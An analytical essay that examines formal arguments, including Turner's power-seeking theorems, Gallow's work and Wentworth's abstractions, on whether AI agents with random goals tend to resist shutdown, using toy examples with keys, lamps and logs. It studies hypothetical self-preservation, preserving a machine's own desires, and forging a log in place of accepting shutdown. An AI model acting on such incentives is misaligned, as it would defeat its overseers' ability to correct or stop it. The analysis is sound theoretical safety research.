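Someone choosing between the beach and a museum on each day of a two-day holiday might most prefer the beach on the first day and the museum on the second. No discounted sum of rewards can represent this preference. If the beach has reward *b*, the museum has reward *m*, and the discount factor is *g*, the preferred plan is worth *b* + *gm*. It beats two days at the beach only if *m* is greater than *b*, and it beats two days at the museum only if *b* is greater than *m*.

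Someone else might care only about seeing the museum at least once. For this person, two days at the beach is worse than the other three plans, which are equally good. But if going to the museum on both days is no better than going only on the second, then *m* = *b*, which makes two days at the beach just as good as the other plans. Rewards that change with the date could represent the person who wants the beach first, but they still can't express "at least once".

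The wish to see the museum at least once violates independence, because the value of a day at the museum depends on what happens on the other day. The person who wants the beach first needn't violate it, but then the same outing has to be worth different amounts on different dates. In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that preferences can be represented by a sum of values with a constant discount factor if they meet, roughly, three conditions: small changes in a stream of outcomes make only small differences to its value; the ranking of two streams depends only on the periods in which they differ, which is independence; and putting the same first period in front of both streams doesn't change their ranking, so preferences stay the same from one date to the next. These are substantive assumptions about what someone wants, and a person who violates them by liking variety needn't be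 incoherent.

(If the agent can stay in either of two states, alternating between them is never strictly better than staying in one, so Turner and colleagues can leave such policies out of their count. A machine that valued variety would make them relevant again.)

Goals that a sum can't express can be more or less favourable to survival than additive goals, 72 per cent of which favour On at *g* = 0.5. If a machine judges each future by its best moment, it chooses On when the waiting state or any of the 16 end states is better than the Off state. This holds for 17/18 of goals, or 94 per cent, however impatient the machine would otherwise be. If it judges each future by its worst moment, On has to be better than Off at both stages, and the share is again 152/306, or about 50 per cent.

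### Caring only about time spent

One proposal lets goals depend on history only through the time spent in each state, with value proportional to that time. It is meant to rule out some of the strange goals that unrestricted histories allow. For example, an agent that pays to go from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A can be rational if it wants to be in different places at different times. Under the proposal, cycling through the three states is worth their average value minus the fees, so staying in the best one is at least as good. The proposal also blocks Shah's construction, which rewards particular actions after particular histories.

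Over *T* steps, On gives the machine one step in the waiting state and *T* − 1 steps in an end state. With uniform values, On is better for a share of

1/(2*T*) + (1 − 1/*T*) × 16/17.

This is the discounted formula with *g* = 1 − 1/*T*. The share is 72 per cent for 2 steps, 90 per cent for 10 and 94 per cent for 100. So the restriction restores convergence, provided the machine has enough time.

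But the restriction is a further assumption about goals that doesn't follow from coherence, and it rules out the goal of a person who wants to see the museum once. Adding "has already seen the museum" to the state could allow that goal, but it would require a more detailed description of the world.

### Observation histories favour survival more strongly

Turner gives an example in which more dependence on history means more convergence. An agent watches a screen of black and white pixels for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it dies, and its actions soon stop affecting what it sees. If it flips the second pixel instead, it can keep changing the picture.

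With four pixels, the survivor has 49 more moves with four choices each, so it can bring about 4^49 (about 3 × 10^29) different observation histories, while the dead agent can bring about only one. If goals are about arbitrary observation histories, dying is best for only about one goal in 3 × 10^29 by the counting rule.

If the agent instead maximises average reward, and the last picture is permanent, only that picture matters. Turner counts 16 possible last pictures for an agent that survives and one for an agent that dies, which gives 16/17, as in the shutdown example. But only 8 of the 16 can occur, because each step flips exactly one pixel, so the number of changed pixels after a fixed number of steps is always even or always odd. The share should therefore be 8/9, or 89 per cent, which makes the contrast slightly larger.

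The effect also applies when a move leaves the agent alive but with less control. With 10,000 pixels, an agent that survives with full control has 10^196 observation histories. If its first move left it able to flip only two pixels from then on, it would have 2^49, or about 5.6 × 10^14. Nearly all goals about observation histories would still favour keeping full control.

Caring about the whole film strongly favours survival, while caring about the whole sequence of actions and observations favours neither choice, because a dead agent sees the same film whatever it presses. It can still press buttons in 4^49 different ways, but a goal about observations gives all of these the same value, so they count as one item. If the screen also showed which button the agent had last pressed, dead or alive, there would be 4^49 films for a live agent and 4^49 for a dead one, and the share of goals favouring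 survival would fall to one half. The effect of extra detail therefore depends on whether it distinguishes mainly between things that a live agent can do or also between things that a dead one can do.

Turner suggests that an ideal agent might be far more dangerous with a random utility function over observation histories than with a random reward function. This holds for random draws, but the very large numbers come from giving every history its own independent value. Two histories that differ in one pixel for one step get unrelated values, and few recognisable goals are like that.

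### Rewards in training are not goals

All these results treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In his 2023 note, Turner warns that his post was wrong to treat reward and utility as the same kind of thing. Utility describes what an agent prefers, while reward, in most reinforcement learning, is a signal that the training process uses to adjust the numbers inside a neural network, usually so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. A robot rewarded in training for every minute that there is coffee on the desk may come to want coffee on the desk, or to want people to thank it, or it may acquire habits that no simple goal describes.

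Training a system on a sum of rewards doesn't guarantee that its own goals will be additive. The robot might end up preferring variety, or following a rule against forcing doors. So adding up rewards in reinforcement learning doesn't justify considering only additive goals. Nor can we infer how patient a trained system is from the discount factor its designers chose.

The mathematics is unaffected, since it only concerns what is optimal for an agent that has such a goal. The comparison between kinds of goal doesn't depend on training either. But predicting how a trained system will behave also requires knowing what goals training tends to produce and how well the system pursues them.

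Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later drop the assumption that policies are optimal. They speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, so most settings would still produce agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad objects that this speculation goes well beyond what they prove and needs its own detailed argument.

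## Goals about a few broad features of the world

Someone who wants coffee on the desk usually doesn't care which drawer is open or where the spoon is. The goals in the last two sections could give a separate value to every such detail. Turner finds this unrealistic for rewards people write, because a world with a trillion states would need a trillion separate numbers. Real designers reward a few things they can observe, such as the dots Pac-Man has eaten.

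A goal about features works in two steps. A feature map sorts the detailed states into groups according to some property, and a utility function then gives each group a number:

U(*s*) = *v*(*f*(*s*)),

where *f*(*s*) is the feature value of state *s* and *v* is the utility of that value. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia article on the thesis, has a similar set-up, in which a utility function takes an outcome "described in some language" and returns a number. If the language has no words for a difference between two outcomes, the difference can't affect the utility.

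In the shutdown example, suppose the keys control a lamp. After On, four of the 16 keys leave it red for ever, four green, four blue and four white. Off leaves it dark, which no key can do. If the machine's goal is about the colour of the lamp, On leads to four feature values and Off to one, so by the counting rule On is better for 4/5 of goals. With *k* colours after On, the share is *k*/(*k* + 1), as it was for end states. The number of keys per colour makes no difference, because the machine needs only one key for the colour its goal ranks highest. If 13 keys gave red and one each gave green, blue and white, the share would still be 4/5.

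Here the feature map lowered the share from 94 per cent, but a map can also raise it. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can go left, to an empty square and a triangle, or right, to an empty square, a circle and a star, and it can stay on any of these squares permanently. If every square has its own value, right is better for 3/5 of goals. If only the shapes matter, the two empty squares have the same value, and right is better for 2/3 of the goals under which at least one shape is worth more than an empty square. Under the remaining goals, left and right are equally good.

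Thorstad's Dreamland is a more extreme case. With 160 resting places behind Off and a separate value for each, On was best for only one goal in eleven. If the map gives all the dream states a single value, the share returns to 16/17. This makes the reply to Thorstad more exact, because the claim that a sophisticated agent would value similar states alike conflicted with a symmetric draw over states but is compatible with a symmetric draw over feature values.

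However, the result now depends on the map from states to features. Turner notes that if the only features are "alive" and "dead", the two are equally likely to be preferred, even where counting states would have favoured survival by a thousand to one. So a convergence claim about features needs some reason for choosing one map over another.

### Ties, and indifference to survival

Suppose instead that shutdown leaves the lamp red, as some of the keys do. Then Off is never strictly better, as in the earlier case where one key after On switched the machine off. The two choices tie for the 1/*k* of goals that rank red first, and On is strictly better for the other (*k* − 1)/*k*.

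| Feature values after On | Off has its own value: On better / Off better | Off shares a value: On better / tie | Off shares a value: machine picks On if it tosses a coin when tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% / 50% | 0% / 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% / 33% | 50% / 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 80% / 20% | 75% / 25% | 88% |
| 16 | 94% / 6% | 94% / 6% | 97% |

With four colours, sharing a value reduces the proportion of goals that strictly favour On from 80 to 75 per cent, but it removes all the goals that favour Off. If the machine breaks ties at random, it stays on more often than before.

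Survival can therefore be a safer prediction for an agent that is indifferent to it. A goal can strictly favour Off only if it values something about the Off state that no running machine can bring about. The most obvious candidate is the fact that the machine is off. An agent that cares about its own existence might want to be off or want to stay on, and a symmetric draw makes these equally likely. An agent that cares only about the lamp has no such reason to want to be off. Tarsney repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A running machine can also meet a goal that requires no action, such as leaving the desk empty.

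*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) makes this point informally. Self-preservation is a convergent goal because a disabled system makes no further progress towards almost any objective, not because life is desirable in itself. Indifference to survival isn't quite enough, though. If the feature is the building's electricity use, and any running machine uses some, then Off has a value of its own even for an agent that doesn't care whether it exists.

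Ties also complicate what "most goals" means. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, say that most variants favour B over A by a factor of *n* if at least *n* times as many variants strictly favour B as strictly favour A. When Off shares a value, no variant strictly favours Off, so the condition holds for every *n*. It holds even when there is only one colour and every goal ties, since zero is at least *n* times zero. It is therefore better to report the share of ties as well.

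Small changes can also break a tie. If running carries a tiny penalty, Off becomes better for all the tied goals, and with four colours On is better for just under 75 per cent of goals. If a passer-by might change the lamp after shutdown and a running machine could change it back, On becomes better for the tied goals too, and so for 100 per cent of goals. A small incentive would therefore get the tied machines to accept shutdown but have little effect on most of the others.

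### Weighted features

Designers often reward a weighted sum of features, such as 5 points for a sword and 2 for a key. The share of goals for which On is strictly better then depends on the signs of the weights. Suppose the 16 keys set four switches in every possible way, and shutdown leaves all four down. The machine's goal gives each switch a weight, which is added to the total if the switch finishes in the up position. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, On is strictly better unless all four are negative, which happens for one goal in 16 and produces a tie. But if the weights are either all positive or all negative, with equal probability, On is strictly better for only half of goals.

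Turner gives the example of an agent that moves on a grid and whose reward is a weighted sum of its two coordinates. Going left takes it to (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and going right takes it to (1, 0) or (1, 1). If both weights are negative, the agent goes left, and it still goes left if the weights are swapped, because both remain negative. So no theorem based on permuting the weights can guarantee that most variants of every such goal favour going right.

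Turner applies the same idea to the strategy game StarCraft II, where the reward is a weighted sum of the resources a player holds at the end. A positive weight on any resource leads the agent to gather it. If all the weights are negative, the agent learns to throw its resources away and then has no reason to care whether it loses. A reader objected that an agent that starts with a large stock might first cripple its opponent, or build more factories to spend faster. Turner accepted that other games could create such incentives, but in StarCraft II the starting stock is small and one or two purchases use it up. The objection still seems a good one outside the game, because getting rid of resources can take as much power as acquiring them.

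Turner and Tadepalli's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items. An agent that never leaves the first room can end up with nothing or with a key. If it can explore three more rooms, it can also end up with a sword, with or without a key. Turner and Tadepalli assume that each item has positive weight and argue that whenever training produces an agent that stays in the first room, swapping the weights of the key and the sword produces one that leaves. An optimal agent would always leave, because a sword and a key are worth more than a key alone.

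But an agent must also be able to find the other rooms. DQN, a learning program from 2015, doesn't learn to leave the first room under any of these weightings. Go-Explore, a later program built to explore, probably could learn to. Turner and Tadepalli think that better training methods will generally be easier to redirect in this way, so a goal's features should affect behaviour more as capability grows.

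### Why agents might compete for the same few things

The researcher John Wentworth suggests choosing the map by looking at the world instead of the agent. In a review of Turner's work on power, he describes a strategy game in which players can build, destroy and move units and buildings. Given enough time, a player can put units anywhere and replace any building by spending resources. The current state of the game therefore affects the distant future mainly through how many resources each player has. More generally, of the many nearby variables an agent can control, only a few, or a summary of them, affect anything far away. Agents that want to control distant things will therefore compete to control the same few. Turner quotes this passage with approval when he discusses coherent preferences, along with Wentworth's remark that the theory should derive "resources" rather than assume them.

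The idea goes back to an earlier post by Wentworth on abstraction. There he considers a variable X surrounded by many noisy variables that nobody observes. These drown out most of the detail in X, so that only a summary, *f*(X), reaches anything far away. A few microns from a transistor, its exact voltage no longer matters, only whether it is on or off. The pull between distant stars depends on their masses, positions and momentum, and not on the plasma churning inside them. If an agent's goal doesn't involve things close to X, Wentworth concludes, the agent cares only about controlling *f*(X). (Turner adds "if it cares at all", since an agent might be indifferent to the summary too.)

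"Far away" can also mean far in the future. An agent's options next year depend mainly on the resources it has gathered by then, and hardly at all on where it put each object today. Money, energy and computing power count as resources because having them now still affects what the agent can do later.

Details can still have physical effects when nobody can use them to steer the outcome. Predicting where a billiard ball will be after many collisions requires the exact starting position of every ball. If even one is unknown, the forecast fails, and the other positions can't be used to steer even though they still affect the result. A better-informed agent might be able to use them, so what is worth competing for depends partly on what the competitors know.

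*Abstractions as Redundant Information* develops the idea mathematically. A good abstraction is information that many separate parts of the world carry. For example, we can work out a gear's overall rotation from any chunk of its metal. Once we know the rotation, measuring the small rattling of one chunk doesn't help us predict the rattling of another chunk far away.

Wentworth also expects real goals to be about such summaries. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (johnswentworth, 2021), he complains that researchers routinely define utility over entire world states, when the usual coherence theorems justify utilities only over outcomes on which the agent can bet. To him, human values seem to be about abstract quantities in people's models of the world, which are neither world states nor outcomes people can bet on. He expects someone to prove, though no one yet has, that agents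 shaped by selection, including machine learning, tend to have goals about natural abstractions, meaning the summaries that carry information to distant parts of the world.

The account explains what agents compete for better than it explains how many would resist shutdown. Take the four switches again, and suppose the distant world responds only to how many are up. A machine with an arbitrary goal about the switches themselves could favour any of 16 settings, and shutdown leaves one of them, so On is strictly better for 15/16 of such goals, or 94 per cent. A machine with a distant aim can favour only five totals, so On is strictly better for 4/5 of these goals, or 80 per cent. The share falls even though the machines now all care about the same number. They may still want different totals, just as two people who compete to control a shared thermostat may want different temperatures. Wentworth's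 argument therefore supports a common interest in control more firmly than a common interest in having more of everything.

The argument covers only distant aims, so it doesn't apply to the twitching robot in Shah's construction, whose goal is about its own movements. The restriction excludes many of the goals about histories for which convergence disappears. Applying the argument to the agents people build still requires showing that they will have distant aims.

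### Features of what a policy brings about

A participant in a forum discussion of Turner's results proposed extending the two-step definition from states to policies. The utility of a policy *π* would be *r*(*f*(*π*)), where *f* lists the features of what the policy brings about and *r* assigns a utility to those features. The features could include facts about what would have happened, such as whether people could have stopped the machine if they had tried. Goals about states or histories can't easily express such facts.

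The proposal suggests a reason for convergence. Most policies achieve nothing in particular and produce nearly the same features, while a few can produce a great variety of features. For most choices of *r*, the best policy will be one of those few policies.

A lock shows how this could work. Suppose the machine must enter a three-digit code, which it knows, before it presses one of the 16 keys. Each key leads to its own end state after the right code, but after a wrong code the keys do nothing and the door stays shut. A policy is a code and a key, so there are 16,000 policies, 16 of which use the right code. The right code would be best for one goal in 1,000 if the machine had an arbitrary utility over policies. If its utility is over end states, all the wrong codes give the same result, so the right code is best for 16/17 of goals.

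The proposal's author was unsure how to make this precise. One doubt was that a typical linear map between spaces of the same size never sends two inputs to the same output, so different policies would always have different features, leaving nothing to group. The author thought the real world was different, because most small changes to a policy have effects that scatter and cancel out. But one part of the policy also has to determine how much the other parts matter, as the code determines whether the key matters. The author suggested comparing a policy that twitches with one that optimises, because changing the target makes a large difference to the optimising policy and none to the twitching one. The author also suspected that this line of argument had a limit, and a follow-up concedes that the reasoning doesn't work as written.

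The lock example works only because the map leaves out the differences between wrong codes. If the lock recorded each wrong code and goals could be about that record, there would be 999 ways to fail, and the right code would be best for only 16 of 1,015 goals (1.6 per cent). So the proposal depends on failures having few features that a goal could be about, but many real failures leave different traces.

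### Goals that need little, or nothing more

Some features take hardly any resources to bring about. A robot that wants one cup of coffee on the desk by noon has to stay on until it has made the coffee, but it doesn't need a fortune. If it is already 99 per cent sure to succeed, more money could raise its chance by at most one percentage point, so a plan to get rich that carries a 2 per cent risk of missing noon isn't worth trying. The robot has a much stronger reason to stay on than to accumulate resources, and once the coffee is there at noon, it has no reason to do either.

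Other goals are already satisfied when the agent starts. Turner and Tadepalli imagine an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* that gets a reward only for being in its initial state. Any reasonable training method will teach it to stay put. If the reward moves to the final state, the agent has to beat the whole game. Counting permuted variants treats these two goals alike, although the first requires almost nothing of the agent.

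An agent whose goal is already satisfied may still have a reason to stay on to keep it satisfied. Suppose the coffee is on the desk and the robot wants it to remain there. If there is a 10 per cent chance that someone would take it once the robot is off, and a running robot would prevent this but has a 2 per cent chance of knocking the cup over, staying on is better. If the desk is in a locked room and nobody will come, switching off is better. The argument that a disabled system makes no further progress doesn't apply here, because the coffee is already on the desk. Whether the robot resists shutdown depends on whether other people or the robot itself pose the greater danger to the cup.

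Wentworth's account doesn't cover goals about the agent's immediate surroundings. The exact voltages in a machine's processor are details that never reach the rest of the world, so a machine that cares about them needn't compete for the variables that do. It may well want to stay on, since it can't adjust the voltages after shutdown. But such a goal stays local only if it is short-lived. If the machine wants particular voltages for the next thousand years, even its own processor at the end of that time is far away in Wentworth's sense, and the machine will need electricity and spare parts.

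## Outcomes described so finely that they include the path

A feature map leaves details out of the state, but a state description can also include more detail, such as a record of how the state came about. Suppose the coffee robot's room contains a logbook that automatically records every action and observation. The logbook is part of the room, so at the end of the day it is part of the final state. A robot that wants to turn left, see the door, turn right and see the desk, in that order, now has a goal about the final outcome, because it wants the day to end with those entries in the logbook.

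This works for any goal about finite histories. Let *s* be the old final state and *h* the complete history, and let the new final state be the pair (*s*, *h*). Define

U′(*s*, *h*) = U(*h*).

Every policy produces the same histories with the same probabilities as before, so it has the same expected utility under U′ as under U. If the history determines the old final state, then each new final state belongs to exactly one history, so the reverse also holds and goals about histories are equivalent to goals about final states.

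If we add a log of key presses to the shutdown example, Off leads to 16 end states instead of one, because the log records which dead key was pressed. On still leads to 16, because each key already had its own end state. The share of goals for which On is better falls from 16/17 to one half, even though the log is the only change to the room. Calling a goal "state-based" therefore guarantees nothing about convergence unless we also specify what the states leave out.

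### Who decides what the state contains

A critic of Turner's results described a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller counts the blog as part of the state, each sequence of actions leads to a different state, and all states have equal power. The share then seems to depend on an arbitrary choice by the modeller.

In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner replies that the modeller doesn't get to choose which states are distinct. An agent receives its observations in a definite format, such as a screen image, and that format and the rules of the task determine which states are distinct. The program does not encode Pac-Man's "game over" screen as 5 googolplex different states, though Turner accepts that optimal agents would tend to run into the ghost if it did.

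This shows that the distinction isn't arbitrary, but it makes the result depend on how the machine is built. If a programmer adds the log file to what the machine can see, the 16 Off states become distinct by Turner's own test. The test also shows only which differences a goal could depend on. A reward function written before the log existed still gives all 16 Off states the same value. If we draw goals only from reward functions of that kind, On remains better for 16/17 of them even when the machine can see the log. The share drops to one half only when every combination of end state and log entry gets its own independent value. Turner made much the same point to his critic, that goals that ignore the log look ordinary in the original world but are a very special group in the enlarged one.

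Including a log of past moves in the state also makes unusual goals easier to write down. For example, it is then simple to reward Pac-Man for starting with an anticlockwise lap of the level. Turner says rewards based on the screen alone can have the same effect but seem harder to specify.

### Records that a machine can change

Ordinary states contain records too. A reader of Steven Byrnes's *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, an essay about AI systems that care about more than future states, pointed out that the world is full of them and that nobody could secretly alter them all. A preference about the far future can therefore be, in effect, a preference about what happens today. (The reader also noted that the line between state and path depends on the timescale. A pupil who wants evenly spaced breaks has a preference about the path through the school day, but on a timetable for the whole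 year, each day is a single state.)

Byrnes replied with two limiting cases. If an agent cares about the logbook and can tamper with it, the agent will do so, and will behave much like any other agent that wants the world to end up a certain way. If the logbook is perfect, he finds it more helpful to say that the agent cares about histories, and that the logbook is a detail of how the designers gave the agent that goal.

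Tampering changes the result in the shutdown example if the goal concerns only what the log contains at the end. A machine that stays on can write any of the 32 possible entries, including "Off, then key 3", while a machine that chooses Off leaves a true record. No goal then strictly favours Off. Half of the goals rank an entry that begins with On highest, and these strictly favour On. For the other half, On and Off tie, because the machine can either choose Off or stay on and forge the entry. If forgery carries even a small penalty, the tied goals favour Off and the split is even again.

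### Reversible physics

The exact state of the physical world may already contain a complete record of its past. Under reversible laws, such as those of Newtonian mechanics, the exact state of the world at one time fixes its state at every earlier time, so two different pasts can never lead to exactly the same present. If someone burns a letter, nobody can read it any more, but the exact motion of the smoke still depends on what the letter said. Under such laws, any ranking of histories up to midnight on 1 January 2050 is therefore also a ranking of the exact states the world could be in at that moment.

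In the shutdown example, a motor that twitches for key 3 will warm the air slightly differently from one that twitches for key 4. The apparently single Off state is therefore at least 16 exact states. If On also leads to 16 exact states, and each of the 32 has its own random value, On is better for only half of goals.

The argument requires every action to leave some trace, since two actions with the same effects would lead to the same state. It also requires the goal to depend on the full state. As Turner notes, reversible physics alone doesn't remove convergence for an agent that observes only part of the world. The smoke from a burned letter may still encode its text, but if differences in the smoke never affect what the agent's camera records, a goal about observations can't depend on them.

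Byrnes calls the equivalence an "irrelevant technicality". Consider an agent that prefers to tell the truth right now. This could be restated as a preference about the world in 2050, but only as an unfathomably complicated one about the arrangement of atoms, and the agent wouldn't behave as if it were pursuing a distant aim. That seems right as advice on how to describe such an agent, but the technicality matters a great deal when we count goals. If we gave every exact physical state its own random value, nearly all the resulting goals would be just as unfathomable, and they would show no convergence. The figure of 16/17 for final outcomes therefore required describing the world's final state coarsely, as well as ignoring how the world got there.

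### Gallow's small and grand worlds

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* allows for such detailed goals from the start. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we don't know. Her desires assign a number to each "world", which is a way things might turn out, as far as she knows. In a small-world decision, some world could result from more than one of her acts. In a grand-world decision, every world also specifies which act she chose.

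Gallow thinks real decisions are grand. If Sia wants to calculate digits of π, she might prefer not to interrupt her work to turn humanity's atoms into something more useful to her, and a model of her decision shouldn't rule out that preference in advance.

The distinction affects which acts desires can justify. Suppose Sia has a sure way to bring about each world, plus an uncertain act that might bring about any of them. In a small-world decision, no desires make the uncertain act better than all the sure ones, because one of the sure acts brings about her favourite world. In a grand-world decision, she might like not knowing what will happen, which can make the uncertain act best. Gallow proves that every act in a grand-world decision is the uniquely best choice under infinitely many possible desires.

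This doesn't yet show how many desires favour each act, so he draws Sia's desires at random under three conditions. Every world has the same average value, each world's value is equally likely to be above or below that average by any given amount, and each world's value is independent of the others.

Under these conditions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse, provided they have different expected consequences (his Proposition 3). This is because reflecting all her desires around the average gives a set of desires that is just as likely as the original and reverses every comparison between expected utilities. If the average is 0.5, for example, values of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8.

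Proposition 3 is consistent with the figure of 16/17 because it compares acts with fixed consequences, whereas On is only the first step of 16 different plans. Off is better than "On, then key 3" for half of goals, and the same is true for each of the other keys. But Off is the best choice overall only if it beats all 16 plans at once.

Proposition 4 says which acts are more likely to come out on top. It assumes that the worlds' values are independent draws from the same normal distribution (the bell curve). Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by

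√(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …),

where the *p*s are the probabilities of the worlds it may lead to. This is 1 for a certain result, 0.71 for a fair coin toss and 0.5 for an even chance of four worlds. In a grand-world decision, the higher this number is, the more likely the act is to be best. If an act has many possible results, good and bad ones tend to average out, so its expected utility is usually close to the middle. An act with a certain result is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. If one act has a certain result and two others each have an even chance of four worlds, the certain act is best for about 40 per cent of goals and each of the others for about 30.

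Gallow doubts that this bias towards leaving less to chance favours the usual instrumental goals. An agent can't easily foresee what it would do with a better mind, so improving itself may leave more to chance. Keeping Sia alive may also leave more to chance if she is a new and disruptive presence in the world.

Under Proposition 5, each act in a grand-world decision with *n* acts is best with a probability of at least 1/2^(*n* − 1), which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. This minimum falls quickly as acts are added. If we treat Off and the 16 plans that begin with On as 17 options, Off is guaranteed only a 1 in 65,536 chance of being best. Its chance would be barely higher than that if its result were a lottery over an enormous number of worlds, because its expected utility would then almost always be close to the average. Off would be best only if all 16 alternatives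 fell below the average, which is as likely as 16 coins all landing tails. If Off has a certain result, it has its usual chance of 1/17.

### Choosing in stages

Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should choose when a decision has several stages. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and keeps to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do later and picks its first step accordingly. The two can behave differently if the best plan is one the agent would later want to abandon. In one of Gallow's puzzles, a sophisticated agent gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning a fact that would make it abandon its best plan.

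In a game that Gallow calls "Take or Wait?", Sia is offered a different prize each day. She can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are 17 prizes and she must take the last if she gets that far. Of her 17 possible plans, 16 involve waiting on the first day. With normally distributed desires and no uncertainty about the prizes, each plan is equally likely to be best, so a resolute Sia waits with probability 16/17. A sophisticated Sia compares the first prize with the best of the 16 still to come. The first is better with probability 1/17, so she also waits with probability 16/17. Both results match the counting rule. Gallow concludes that, other things being equal, agents with random desires will be biased towards having more choices later.

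A similar comparison explains why Sia will tend to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will lead her to choose *a*. Because she may care whether her desires change as well as which prize she gets, there are three possible worlds to compare, and she keeps her desires in two of them. Gallow argues that she is more than 50 per cent likely to keep them, and the counting rule puts the probability at two thirds. If she cares only about the prize, keeping her desires is strictly better half of the time and makes no difference otherwise.

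Having more choices later isn't the same as surviving. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. With at most two rounds, she has three plans: stop at once, play once, or play twice. If every possible ending has its own normally distributed value, stopping at once is best for only about 36 per cent of goals, even though no other plan guarantees survival. (These goals give death no special weight. An agent that needed to be alive to get anything it wanted would choose differently.)

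Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology, and thinks his results support Bostrom's fears about catastrophe only weakly, if at all. His scepticism about survival carries less weight for shutdown, because the safe option in Russian roulette takes away Sia's later choices but leaves her alive, whereas being switched off takes away both. If Sia would make no choices after being switched off, the bias towards later choices that Gallow does find is a bias against shutdown.

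### Whether a machine that is off still acts

Gallow finds a bias towards having more choices later, which seems to conflict with Turner's finding of no bias for arbitrary histories. Gallow's worlds can include every choice Sia makes, just as Turner's histories include every action.

Gallow's game ends when Sia takes a prize, so she makes no more choices, whereas Turner's agent keeps acting after it "dies", though its actions have no effect. If the list of actions in the shutdown example ended at Off, one history would begin with Off and 16 with On, and the share would return to 16/17. Conversely, suppose Sia has to press a "take" or "wait" button on each of 16 days, and the buttons do nothing once she has a prize. Then 32,768 sequences begin with "take" and the same number begin with "wait". If she can care about every press, the bias towards waiting disappears.

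So the results are compatible. In Gallow's terms, a grand-world description needs 16 worlds after Off if pressing a dead key counts as a choice, and only one if it doesn't.

The even split is fragile. Suppose the machine presses one, two or three keys after its first choice, and every sequence of keys after On counts as a separate item. The table shows the share of goals for which On is better, for each choice of which differences count after Off.

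| What counts as a difference after Off | 1 key | 2 keys | 3 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every key | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Every key except the last | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Only whether each key is odd or even | 88.9% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Nothing, because the list of actions ends | 94.1% | 99.6% | 99.98% |

If a log misses a single keypress after Off, the share is back at 16/17. If it blurs every keypress, the share approaches 100 per cent as the sequence gets longer. And if Off ends the list, goals about arbitrary histories favour staying on at least as strongly as goals about the 16 end states did. (All of this assumes that a short history is as likely to have a high value as a long one.)

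Which row applies depends on what "off" means. When a computer loses power, its program stops and issues no further actions, so the last row seems to apply. A robot locked in a box with its program still running can keep acting, even though nothing outside the box changes. Turner and his critic argued about this. Turner objected that a log of everything the agent does, even after someone has blown it up, would have to be supernatural, and that an ordinary security camera wouldn't have this effect. The critic replied that the robot could instead be shut in a box, which is practically equivalent to being dead if the box is a small enough part of the world.

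Each seems right about his own case. Turner's null result is a better model of confinement than of shutdown, and a machine with an arbitrary goal about histories may well have reason to avoid losing power. But this doesn't show that it has reason to pursue the other usual instrumental goals. Suppose a machine can spend its first step earning money or spinning in a circle, and will run for the same length of time either way. The same number of action sequences follow each choice, so in a world without chance, arbitrary goals about histories favour neither.

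### Which differences an agent may care about

Any count of outcomes depends on which differences matter to the agent. Philosophers have faced the same problem when deciding which preferences are inconsistent. Choices that look wasteful under one description of the outcomes can make sense under another, as with the agent that pays to travel in a circle.

The philosopher John Broome gives a similar case. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences are circular. But we can split "staying at home" into two outcomes, one in which he turned down Rome and one in which he turned down the mountains. He can then consistently rank the first above Rome, Rome above the mountains,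 and the mountains above the second.

Broome allows such a split only if it would be rational to prefer one of the two outcomes to the other. Maurice's two ways of staying at home are therefore different outcomes if avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference. Otherwise, they are the same outcome and his preferences are irrational. Broome thinks some such limit is necessary because otherwise one could remove any circle by splitting outcomes, and the rule against circular preferences would forbid nothing. He uses this against a moderate version of David Hume's view of reason, on which any consistent preferences are acceptable. He argues that a consistency requirement rules something out only if reason also requires people to be indifferent between some outcomes.

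James Dreier, a philosopher more sympathetic to Hume, also takes seriously the worry that decision theory could become empty. If outcomes can be described as finely as one likes, its axioms no longer rule out any pattern of choice. Shah's construction is an extreme case, since it makes a robot's twitching optimal by letting the robot's goal refer to each twitch.

*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the moderate Humean. It argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem captures everything relevant to the agent, so the theory can't be used to judge whether that description is legitimate. On this view, Broome has shown that we need a separate theory of how to describe decisions, but he hasn't shown that reason constrains what people may care about.

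Broome's test would probably merge the 16 dead keys into one outcome, since it is hard to see what could justify preferring one to another. On would then be better for 16/17 of goals. But if the machine had promised to press key 3 if it ever chose Off, keeping the promise and breaking it would be different outcomes, and the share would be 16/18, or 89 per cent. It would also be odd to assume that agents are still as likely to prefer breaking the promise as keeping it. The test can also merge outcomes after On. If nothing could justify preferring any of the 16 end states to the others, they would count as one outcome, and without the promise the share would fall to one half.

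When descriptions are unrestricted, every dead key may count, so the share is one half if the machine can still press keys after Off. But a finer description changes the share only if it separates things the agent can choose between. Maurice's two ways of staying at home differ in what he was offered, which he doesn't control, so in any one decision he can bring about only one of them.

The 2017 reply allows either count, depending on whether dead keys matter to the machine's goal. This fits well with Turner's point about encodings. The encoding limits which differences a machine's goal could depend on, but we still have to find out which of them it does depend on.

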